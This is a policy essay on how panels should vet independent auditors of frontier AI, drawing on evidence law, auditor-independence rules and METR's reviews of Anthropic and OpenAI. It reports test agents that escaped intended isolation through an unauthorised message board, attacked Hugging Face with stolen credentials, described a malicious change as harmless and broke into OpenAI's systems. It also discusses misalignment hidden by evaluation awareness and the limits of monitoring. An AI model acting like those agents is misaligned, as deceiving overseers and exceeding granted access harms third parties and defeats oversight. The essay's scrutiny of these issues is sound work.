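These problems arose together in METR's work on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). The report covers several dangers, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It covers models that existed on 15 July 2026, including one that Anthropic used only internally.

One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's argument about misalignment is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it tried to produce bad behaviour through training, a review of how it trained the models in question, and tests of those models' behaviour. It judges that each of these makes such misalignment either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

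Several moderately strong arguments can add up to a strong one, as Justice Stevens pointed out in Joiner. But they add up to less if they share a weakness. If Claude models tend to recognise tests, for example, Anthropic could have been too optimistic about both its earlier models and the new ones. A panel should ask the auditor to look for shared weaknesses like this.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

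They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had admitted that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grew, that evaluation awareness might be more common than it thought, and that some misalignment that appears only in particular situations might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected. If a method gives the same reassuring result for a safe model and a dangerous one, that result is poor evidence of safety. This problem becomes more serious as models improve, because their limited ability will eventually no longer be a reason for reassurance.

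METR saw the internal version of Anthropic's report. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but outsiders cannot check whether METR interpreted those examples correctly. The review was also relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the review, although it made no redactions and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

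If METR had offered this review at a vetting hearing, the panel could reasonably have accepted its criticism of Anthropic's claims. METR compared those claims with Anthropic's own evidence, so another specialist with the internal report could follow the reasoning and disagree at a particular step. The overall estimate of low risk is harder to accept as an official finding, because it depends on a judgement about how much the models' limited abilities reduce the danger, and nobody knows how often such judgements are right. METR called the estimate a best guess, which seems appropriate.

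METR had made a similar distinction in reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that there was little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) published its original review and an update that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. In the update, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR was partly persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. A panel should therefore ask a reviewer whether it is judging the developer's conclusion or the argument for it.

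### What more access can change

METR has had much more access in some assessments than in others. In a June progress report to its supporters, METR (2026) said that broad analysis and deep access had allowed one project to put a limit on risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR has an interest in telling its supporters that access is valuable, but the claim is plausible, since a reviewer who sees only the developer's report cannot find what the developer left out.

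Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive other information for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research by then. The October review was about misalignment, so comparing the two reviews cannot show exactly what difference the extra access made.

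The extra access also created a problem for readers, who could not see most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted this evidence because it might help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

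In court, a judge would hesitate to admit an expert opinion based mostly on documents the other side could not examine. The best solution for a vetting hearing is probably to let the objector's specialist read the evidence under the same security rules as the panel. If the hearing takes place before the audit, the panel could instead require that another specialist be able to check the secret evidence later. The public report should include a table like METR's, so readers at least know how much of the conclusion they must take on trust.

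### Audits carried out by AI

An audit can involve more material than people have time to read, so auditors will increasingly use AI for part of the work. AI can make a review faster but can also miss evidence, as it did in Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic began with about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) from tests in which the company thought Claude might have reached the internet. It relied on an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting files to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

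Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

No human team could have read that many records. But the second search does not show how many incidents it would miss. Claude saw only about 2 percent of the transcripts, so it could not catch anything the initial scan had missed. The four known incidents are also a small test, because a search that misses one incident in five would still find all four about 41 percent of the time. An auditor could get a better estimate of the miss rate by hiding several dozen invented incidents among the transcripts, including some without obvious signs of internet access.

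Another difficulty arises when the AI comes from the company under audit. Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. This review may catch errors, but if Claude were misaligned in a way that Anthropic had failed to notice, its approval would be very weak evidence that the assessment was right. An auditor should also use a model from a different developer and have people check a sample of its work.

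### Proposed Rule 707

American courts face a similar problem when a party wants to use an AI system's output as evidence. Rule 702 applies if an expert witness relies on the system, but it doesn't clearly apply if the party presents the output without an expert. A party could have a technician type in a question and print the answer, though the technician knows nothing about how reliable the system is.

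The federal committee on evidence rules proposed Rule 707, which would require AI output offered without an expert to meet the same conditions as expert testimony. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025, with the Justice Department opposed, to publish the proposal for public comment until February 2026.

The rule is still a proposal. According to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to recommend action yet. Some commentators had argued that there was no problem to solve, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee revised the draft and planned to consult specialists in AI and law at its autumn meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated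 in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

Under the revised draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its result. A judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, such as convincing validation tests. The draft note also advises judges to consider whether:

- the system's training data are representative enough for the case;
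- anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances;
- the system keeps records that would let someone reproduce or audit its output;
- independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it;
- the opposing party knows enough about how and why it works.

The note advises judges to reject AI evidence in most cases if nobody can explain how the AI reached its result. The party offering the evidence can overcome this by showing that the process has a low error rate, for example through validation studies.

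The rule would not govern a vetting hearing even if it took effect, because the hearing is not a trial, but the panel could borrow most of the list. Nobody can fully explain why a language model judged one transcript suspicious and another harmless, so auditors who use such models will need good validation studies. They should also keep the exact version of the model that they validated. If the developer updates the model halfway through the audit, the earlier results may no longer apply.

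The person who signs the audit should have to understand these limits. Otherwise an auditor could be like the technician who prints the answer, but an official might still treat the auditor's signature as an expert opinion.

### Too strict or too lax

The court's questions create a dilemma for AI audits. If the panel required a known error rate, settled standards and general acceptance, it would exclude nearly every audit of a frontier model. METR's October review would fail, even though it contains a valuable warning about the limits of Anthropic's evidence. Officials would then have only the developer's own report, which would not have to pass the same test.

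If the panel required only that a method be testable in principle, and left doubts about the results to later readers, almost any method would pass. A team could run a weak test for two weeks, find nothing and receive official recognition for its report. The next team could then cite that decision as precedent. Courts admitted bad forensic evidence for decades by relying on earlier decisions in this way.

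The solution is to judge the method together with the conclusion the auditor wants to draw. A method too weak to show that a model is safe may be good enough to show something more limited. Judges already do this. In *Glynn*, the judge let a ballistics examiner testify but not claim near-certainty. In *Gissantaner*, the DNA evidence supported a statement about who had contributed to a mixture, but the prosecutor still had to prove that Gissantaner had possessed the gun.

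### Admitting narrow conclusions

The panel should therefore admit narrow conclusions and exclude broad ones such as "safe". A narrow conclusion would name the version of the model, what the auditor did, how much effort and access it had, and what it found. It would also mention any important flaw that the method could have missed. The following examples are invented:

| Method | Conclusion to admit | Conclusion to exclude |
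|---|---|---|
| Ability test | "With these tools and 300 hours of testing, the model broke into 2 of 20 practice networks." | "The model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack." |
| Attack on safeguards | "Four testers found no way past the filter in ten days. They had found 8 of 10 known weaknesses in similar filters." | "The filter is secure." |
| Test for misbehaviour | "The model did not disable its monitoring in 500 trials, but it sometimes wrote that it might be in a test." | "The model is aligned." |
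| Review of a risk report | "The developer's evidence does not rule out hidden misalignment." | "The developer's models are safe." |

An auditor can often show that a model is dangerous more directly than that it is safe. If a model breaks into a well-defended practice network, the auditor has demonstrated that it can breach that network. A hundred failed attempts would not rule out that ability, because a more skilled tester might succeed. An official finding that a model is dangerous should still rest on a demonstration, not suspicion alone, because Taylor and colleagues' team wrongly suspected three sound models.

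The panel can apply this rule before the audit, without seeing the results, because the auditor's filing has to set out what it would conclude from each likely result. The panel can cross out conclusions that the test wouldn't support, or ask for a better test if the auditor wants to keep them. For example, an auditor who wanted to conclude that a model could not help a novice make a pathogen would need much more than a written biology quiz.

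One objection is that officials need to know whether a model is safe enough to release, which they can't learn from a list of narrow findings alone. Someone has to combine the findings, and the auditor may be more qualified to do that than a government official. The auditor should therefore be allowed to give an overall opinion in a separate part of the report, with reasons and a rough probability, as long as the opinion has no legal effect of its own. METR's best guess would belong there. How much risk the public should accept is partly a political question, which an auditor has no special authority to answer.

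Developers may also present a narrow finding as a broad one. A company whose filter survived ten days of attacks could announce that it had passed an independent safety audit. Illinois gives developers this opportunity by having them publish the audit summary themselves. A state could require the summary to repeat the auditor's conclusion word for word and state its limits in the same paragraph. It could also let the auditor publish a correction if the developer described the result differently.

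## Testing whether the auditor is independent

A competent team with a sound method may still go easy on a developer that it hopes to work for again. American expert witnesses also work for one side, and the lawyers who choose and pay them can quietly drop anyone whose opinion doesn't help their client. The common complaint that AI auditors are less independent than expert witnesses is therefore only partly right.

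A vetting panel has to decide which of an auditor's contracts, shareholdings and past jobs make an honest report too unlikely, because it cannot see whether the auditor has an open mind.

### How courts treat paid experts

American judges mostly leave it to the jury to weigh an expert's bias. In *Tagatz v. Marquette University* (1988), a professor who was suing his employer for discrimination testified as his own expert on the statistics. The appeals court found no rule against this, and thought that whoever decided the case could take the obvious conflict of interest into account. But in most states an expert may not work for a share of the winnings, and judges sometimes disqualify an expert who has learned one side's secrets and then goes to work for the other.

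A panel that followed the American approach would admit an AI auditor with almost any tie to the developer and let readers discount the report. But those readers, unlike jurors, would have no cross-examination or opposing expert to help them.

English civil courts give experts a duty to help the court, which overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay them. Experts must state in their reports that they understand this duty and have complied with it, and they can face consequences if the statement is false. In *Liverpool Victoria Insurance v Zafar* (2019), a doctor had reported that a man recovered from a car accident within about a week. After the man's solicitor asked for a change, the doctor wrote a new report saying the symptoms lasted for months, without examining the man again. The doctor received a suspended prison sentence for contempt of court, which the Court of Appeal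 considered too lenient.

A similar duty would help an honest AI auditor resist a developer that wanted softer wording, because the auditor could point to the penalty. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the report to certify the results, but the ban on false statements in the Illinois General Assembly's text covers developers and does not mention auditors. An auditor who lied might still be liable under other laws, such as fraud laws.

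Canada goes further and makes impartiality a condition of admitting expert testimony. The leading case, *White Burgess Langille Inman v. Abbott and Haliburton Co.* (2015), involved auditors. A company's shareholders hired the accounting firm Grant Thornton, whose work, in their view, revealed mistakes by the company's previous auditors. They sued the previous auditors for negligence and chose a partner from a different Grant Thornton office as their expert. The previous auditors objected that she could not be impartial, because the case set her firm's opinion against theirs and her firm might be liable if the court rejected its opinion.

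The Supreme Court of Canada held that an expert must be able and willing to give fair, objective and non-partisan evidence. A useful test is whether the opinion would stay the same if the other side had hired the expert. The procedure has several steps:

- The expert acknowledges the duty under oath, which is normally enough.
- An opponent who objects must show a realistic concern that the expert cannot or will not comply.
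- The party offering the expert must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the expert can and will.
- An expert who passes may still be excluded later, if the judge thinks the evidence would do more harm than good.

The Court expected judges to exclude experts at the first stage only in very clear cases. Being an employee of one side is not enough to exclude an expert, although a direct financial interest in the outcome is more serious. The Court also rejected a test based on whether a reasonable observer might suspect bias. It found the accountant's evidence admissible because nothing showed that she was unable or unwilling to be fair.

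The Canadian procedure would suit a vetting hearing, because an objector could raise a specific tie and the auditor would then have to answer. But the Canadian threshold would be too low, because nearly every AI auditor could sincerely promise to be fair and the panel could rarely prove otherwise.

Accountants have stricter rules than expert witnesses. Their professional code requires an auditor to be independent in appearance as well as in fact, so an accountant who owns shares in a client cannot audit it, however honest they are. Investors need this protection because they cannot inspect the company's books or question the auditor. People who rely on a frontier audit are in the same position, so the accountants' rule is a better model for AI auditors than the Canadian one.

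### Ties that expert witnesses rarely have

AI auditors often depend on the developer for access. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a drug company to hand over its studies to an opponent's expert, even if the company considers the expert hostile. Most outside testers of frontier models have no such right, and a developer that dislikes their last report can decline to invite them back. Compliance auditors in Illinois will have a legal right to the materials they need, but the developer can still hire someone else the next year.

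Auditors also need a great deal of computing power. Testing a model many times, or using AI to read its records, can cost more than staff salaries, and developers often provide free credits for their own models. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that thieves used METR's credits for three weeks before the organisation noticed, partly because it was used to running experiments that consumed so much.

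Many people qualified to audit an AI developer have worked for one and may still own its shares. A former employee with most of their savings in those shares could lose heavily from a damning audit. An auditor with shares in a rival has an incentive to be too harsh.

Former employees are still valuable, because they know how a developer makes decisions and where it might hide a problem. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, OpenAI alumni founded AVERI, which wants to set standards for AI audits. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works at AVERI. Testers also move to developers, and a tester who hopes for a well-paid job at one has a reason to be agreeable long before anyone makes an offer.

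Finally, frontier AI auditors have very few clients. A doctor who testifies about injuries can lose one law firm's business and still work for hundreds of others. If three audit firms shared six developers equally, each would have two clients, and offending one could cost a firm half its income from frontier audits.

Some AI auditors are more financially independent than expert witnesses because they take no payment, but they are much less independent when it comes to access. METR's work at OpenAI is a good example of both.

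### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on AI agents that it had meant to keep apart. The agents found a way to exchange messages and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

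In line with its standard policy, METR took no fee but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, and it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The investigators had about 1,300 records of what agents had done, many of them millions of words long, and only six days at OpenAI's offices. They considered it completely infeasible to investigate an incident of this size in that time without AI.

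The credits are less worrying than a fee of the same size would have been, because the investigators spent them on the investigation and could not use them to pay salaries. It matters more that they analysed the records with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were running on. Most of the other agents used an internal research model that METR could not query.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described the change as harmless. The model's summary did not make clear that this description was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of the model to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because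 other agents on the message board had approved it. METR did not catch the model lying, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI probably wouldn't have let the investigators send its confidential records to a competitor's model, but they might have been able to run an openly available one on OpenAI's premises.

OpenAI also had considerable control over the inquiry. It set the period that the investigators could examine, which left out the agents' use of message boards in training since May and their later break-in to OpenAI's systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked for, and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and allowed only 30 quotations from the agents' private reasoning, although METR's confidential version had more than 100. METR changed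 some of the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

In an unusually candid footnote, METR explains that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. METR stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

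There are good reasons to believe the main findings. They are embarrassing for OpenAI, and the investigators checked the data they received. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the attack. After METR pointed out this sample's limitations, OpenAI provided a much larger set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to an agent in their records. They concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Any auditor whose evidence comes from the developer should run a check like this.

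The inquiry was better than none. As Platformer noted, OpenAI gave outsiders access voluntarily and did not have to publish this much detail. Strict independence rules could discourage such invitations, so they should apply only to audits with legal effect. If METR had submitted its report as an audit with legal effect, a panel could have accepted the findings about what the agents did. But the panel should not have treated the report as an independent verdict on OpenAI's safety, because OpenAI had helped decide which questions METR could answer.

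### What the state laws forbid

The new laws in Illinois and California deal with some of these ties, but none deals with all of them.

| Issue | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay that depends on the result | Forbidden | Forbidden | No specific rule |
| Shares and other financial interests | Auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other | Auditor must manage conflicts so that they do not affect its judgement | Forbidden if reasonably likely to impair independence |
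| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | No specific rule | Forbidden |
| Former employees of the developer | No specific rule | No specific rule | 12-month wait for people who had a material role in the subject of the audit |
| Seeking a job with the developer | No specific rule | No specific rule | Forbidden during the audit |
| Control by the developer | No specific rule | No operational or management dependence, and no control over conclusions | General duty to use independent judgement |
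| Disclosure | Audit report lists staff members' conflicts | Annual report on relevant changes in funding and governance | Audit report describes gaps in access, but need not describe funding |

The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". The phrase clearly covers shares in the developer that the audit firm owns, but it is less clear whether it covers shares that the firm's employees own. The Act separately requires the audit report to list the conflicts of interest of everyone involved, which would be odd if every such conflict already disqualified the firm. A developer could therefore argue that the lead auditor may own shares in the developer as long as the report lists them.

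Free credits would probably be allowed in Illinois, since the developer may compensate its auditor and credits are arguably a form of payment. They might cause more trouble under SB 813, which in the version on GovBuddy requires the agency to consider whether an auditor has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. An auditor that could not read its evidence without the developer's own model would seem to be operationally dependent. The agency could settle this by saying so in its criteria.

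AB 1405 has the most precise rules for individuals. An earlier version on CalMatters would also have banned auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. Legislators removed that ban, so an auditor can now apply for a job with a developer immediately after giving it a favourable report. The enacted law does protect an audit firm's employees if they report its misconduct to the state. This could be valuable because they are the most likely to know that a client pressed for a better result.

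AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from its independence rules if they follow their profession's rules. They must still follow a long, detailed code that their own regulator enforces. But the code's drafters were not thinking of AI developers, so it may give little guidance on free credits or on access that a developer can withdraw. Large accounting firms also do business with developers. PwC, for instance, agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. A panel should ask an accounting firm about such deals instead of relying on the exemption.

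The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI systems, also has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. A shared standard can strengthen an evaluator's position, because a developer that demands a veto over the report cannot easily find another member that will agree to one. But evaluators can ignore the standard, and the organisations behind it need developers' cooperation. Brundage and colleagues similarly want standard terms for every audit, to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

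The European Union has not settled its rules either. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified the outside evaluators of the most advanced models should be.

### Ties that should disqualify an auditor

A panel should reject an auditor whose pay depends on the result, as both Illinois and SB 813 require. The rule should also cover less obvious arrangements, such as a promise of consulting work if the audit goes well.

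The hearing should also disqualify any audit firm or team member that owns shares or options in the developer or a direct competitor. Shares in a broad investment fund are harmless enough to ignore. A former employee who cannot sell their shares in a private developer could still explain to the team how the developer works, but should not test anything or help write the conclusions.

People should not audit a system they helped build, or a developer that employed them in a relevant job during the past year. Discussing a job with the developer during the audit should also disqualify an auditor. The panel can require auditors to agree not to join the developer for 12 months after the audit, which would restore the rule that California dropped. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods both before and after an audit. A much longer ban would probably drive away too many of the few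 people who can do the work.

The developer must not be able to veto the report or change its conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of its risk report, and a review the developer can veto should have no legal effect. The developer does need a way to correct factual errors and protect secrets. It could send the auditor written corrections, with a copy to the panel, and the panel could settle disputes over redactions.

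### Ties that need only disclosure

Other ties are too common or too weak to justify rejection. They include free credits used only for the audit, jobs at the developer several years ago, and donations from people with investments in AI. The auditor should give amounts as well as descriptions. "The developer supplied $400,000 of computing and 40 percent of the auditor's income last year" is much more informative than "some support from the developer".

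An auditor that uses the developer's own model should also report how it checked the model's work. If the auditor did not seriously check that work, the panel should reject any conclusion that depends on the model.

Disclosure is weaker protection than it seems. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they could keep it secret, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A guessing game with students is very different from a professional audit, but the result is a reason not to let disclosure excuse a large conflict.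 The panel should decide what a disclosed tie means for the report rather than leave that to readers.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Even an auditor who passed all these tests would know that the developer could choose someone else next year. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since the 1990s, many of its factories have had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The auditors needed government approval, but each factory chose and paid its own.

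Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 factories and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years. The other 240 continued as before. Under the new rules:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
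- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for a proper audit;
- independent engineers went back to some of the factories and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors reported that 7 percent of the factories under the old rules exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

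The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The factories' emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions.

Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. A hearing on a firm's character, training and equipment would have reached the same answer for both kinds of audit, even though the firm's reports were much less reliable when the factory was its client. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors.

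The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. Repeat measurements might have made auditors honest even if the factories had still paid them. The higher fee could also have mattered, because some factories had been paying too little to cover a proper audit.

### Would it work with six developers?

Gujarat's reform would be both easier and harder to copy for frontier AI. Illinois would have only about six audits a year, so the fees would be easy to collect in one fund. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic donations are unpredictable and too small. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund. But the Forum's members are the developers, so someone else should decide which auditors get the money, or auditors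 would still depend on the companies they audit.

Random assignment is harder to use for AI audits. Gujarat had hundreds of similar factories and many firms that could measure smoke. If only three firms can audit frontier developers, a draw gives each developer a one-in-three chance of getting the same firm as last year. Every firm will soon audit every developer again, so an auditor might stay friendly with all of them. Some firms will also lack the right specialists or have a conflict of interest. The panel could approve firms for each kind of audit, and the state could then draw from those without a conflict.

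The repeat audits that Brundage and colleagues suggest could still work at this scale. Suppose three firms each do two audits a year, and a second team repeats one of the six, chosen at random after the reports are in. Each firm has a one-in-three chance of a repeat in any year, and an 87 percent chance of at least one within five years. That should worry a firm that cares about its reputation. The second team's result would be harder to interpret than a second reading from a chimney, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a developer's internal controls are adequate. Repeats would be most useful for narrow questions, such as whether staff ran a test before the release or whether a filter blocked a given set of requests.

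The Gujarat reform also did nothing about dependence on access, which is probably the most important tie for those who test models. An engineer can measure a chimney in a day with portable equipment, but a model tester needs the developer's model, computing and staff for weeks. The solution is to give whichever auditor the state assigns a legal right to all of these, with the same access and credits for each auditor, so that the developer can't withdraw them. American air accident investigators have long worked this way. They can demand evidence from an aircraft manufacturer and use its engineers' knowledge, but the government agency writes the report.

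A vetting panel cannot make these changes, because it can only accept or reject the auditor that a developer has chosen. If there were enough firms, it could reduce the problem a little by refusing to approve the same firm for the same developer more than three years in a row. In Illinois, the legislature would have to make the changes. It could still require the developer to be audited and to pay for the audit, but have the state draw the auditor's name from an approved list.

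## Ruling on an application, with a worked example

After the hearing, the panel decides what the auditor may do. A plain yes or no would often be a poor choice, because many auditors will be fit for only part of the job they propose.

The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has made similar decisions about private testing laboratories since 1988. These laboratories certify products such as power tools, and employers rely on the certificates to meet safety rules. Under eCFR's *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* (2026), a laboratory must prove that it more likely than not meets the requirements. It must also specify what it wants to test and how, and OSHA can ask for evidence that the methods work. OSHA then issues a letter listing what the laboratory may certify. For example, OSHA's *DEKRA Certification Inc* (2026) allows one company to use nine more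 test standards, for products including battery chargers, lawnmowers and industrial robots.

OSHA has an easier job than an AI panel would, because it can usually check a laboratory against published test standards. But its forms of approval would work for AI auditors too.

### Four possible rulings

| Ruling | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence supports the whole plan | A firm may do the compliance audit it proposed |
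| Approve for named questions only | The auditor is fit for part of the plan | A team may test hacking ability but not help with biological weapons |
| Approve on conditions | The auditor can fix a practical problem by a set date | A team may start once it replaces a biologist who has left |
| Refuse | The auditor has a disqualifying tie, or cannot answer any of its questions | A firm owns shares in the developer |

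The most common ruling will probably be approval limited to named questions. It resembles the decision in *Tassin v. Sears*, where the judge admitted an engineer's opinion on one safer saw design and excluded the opinions on other designs. The panel should list both what it has approved and what it has not, so that nobody mistakes a limited approval for a general one. OSHA's regulation also forbids laboratories to misrepresent the scope of their approval, and a similar rule should cover both the auditor and the developer.

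Conditions work well for practical problems. DEKRA, for instance, must tell OSHA as soon as possible about any change in its ownership, facilities or key personnel. But a panel that cannot agree may be tempted to use conditions to avoid a refusal. If it approves a test on condition that the auditor later shows it works, it has approved an unproven test.

A refusal should explain what the auditor would have to change. If OSHA's staff think a laboratory falls short, they must list the requirements it has missed and give it one chance to revise its application. In *Curtis-Straus LLC*, OSHA made a preliminary finding to deny the renewal of a laboratory's approval, then renewed it after the laboratory revised its application. An AI panel could allow one revision within five working days. With unlimited revisions, a weak auditor could keep resubmitting its plan until the panel had in effect designed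 the audit.

OSHA's procedure is much too slow to copy in full. DEKRA applied in February 2025, inspectors visited its German site a month later, and OSHA announced its final decision in March 2026. OSHA also asked the public for comments and received none, which is a reason to pay an objector rather than hope one appears.

### The reasons a panel should publish

OSHA must give written reasons for its decisions, but the reasons can be brief. In its notice on DEKRA, OSHA mentions that inspectors found some failures to meet the requirements and that the company dealt with them. A reader cannot tell whether the failures were missing forms or faulty instruments.

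An AI panel should publish enough for a specialist who missed the hearing to disagree with it at a particular step:

- the exact question, model and team that it approved;
- the evidence that the method works, including the detection rate and false alarm rate;
- the objector's main arguments, and why the panel accepted or rejected each one;
- the auditor's ties to the developer, and why they do not disqualify it;
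- the conclusions that the auditor may not draw;
- a description of any secret evidence that affected the decision;
- the date on which the approval ends, and any event that would end it sooner.

The panel should also record any disagreement among its members. If one technical member thought a test was too easy, later panels and rival auditors would want to know why.

### How closely an appeals body should look

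An appeals body could decide afresh whether the auditor was fit (full review), or overturn the panel's ruling only if it was unreasonable (deferential review).

Until 1997, American appeals courts disagreed about how strictly to review a trial judge's ruling on an expert witness. LSU Law counts six federal circuits that reversed the judge only for a manifest error, four that looked for an abuse of discretion, and two that reviewed the exclusion of experts especially strictly. In Joiner, the U.S. Supreme Court chose abuse of discretion for all such rulings.

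An appeals judge has good reason to defer to most of a vetting panel's technical findings. The panel's members will have read the auditor's plan and questioned the specialists, while the judge would have only the written record and probably less technical knowledge. Full review would also take longer, and the developer might replace the model before the appeal ended.

The main drawback of deferential review is inconsistency. The Federal Judicial Center discusses conflicts within and between circuits as a possible consequence. Some inconsistency is reasonable when the facts differ, as when one team is more skilled than another. It is harder to defend when two panels disagree about whether the same set of hacking puzzles predicts real attacks, because the answer does not depend on who applied. A larger panel should settle that kind of disagreement.

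Courts should give questions of law full review, because they are better placed than a panel of AI specialists to decide what "financial interest" means in the Illinois Act, or whether the auditor had a fair chance to answer an objection.

The objector must be able to appeal too. If only rejected auditors could appeal, the appeals body could overturn refusals but never approvals, and a panel that disliked being overturned would learn to approve. The appeals body should also apply the same standard to refusals and approvals, as the Supreme Court required in Joiner.

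Neither OSHA's regulation nor California's new law, SB 813, offers much of a model for appeals. The Department of Labor does not review OSHA's final decisions on laboratories. The text of SB 813 on GovBuddy sets out no appeal for an auditor the agency rejects, although the auditor could probably still challenge the decision in court under the state's general administrative law. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that an earlier version of the bill left judicial review unclear, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

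### What an approved audit should be worth in a lawsuit

If a law requires an audit, a report from an approved auditor should satisfy that law. It is harder to decide how much the report should count when someone sues the developer over harm. California considered three answers while it worked on SB 813:

| Version | Effect in court | Position of an injured person |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of March 2025 | A certificate is a complete defence | The claim fails unless the misconduct was intentional |
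| Amendment agreed in spring 2025 | A certificate creates a presumption that the developer took due care | The person must produce evidence against the presumption |
| Law of September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the claim | The court considers the audit along with the other evidence |

Under the 2025 bill, the state attorney general would have chosen private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary, so the bill offered developers a legal defence as a reason to accept the cost and scrutiny. The law firm Pillsbury called this defence a "certification shield" and expected it to reduce uncertainty and encourage responsible innovation. A developer could have known what it had to do before releasing a product, instead of waiting for a jury to decide after an accident. Certifiers would also have required "heightened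 care", more than the ordinary care that negligence law demands.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian. The family could not hold either the company or the developer liable, because neither intended the death. Certified developers would also have little reason to keep looking for new dangers, according to the analysis.

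The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people bringing such claims, made a stronger argument. A developer that meets a good safety standard can already cite this in court as evidence of reasonable care, so the defence would matter most when the certifier's standard was inadequate. That is also when an injured person most needs to be able to sue. The argument is convincing, even though these lawyers would lose business if the defence became law.

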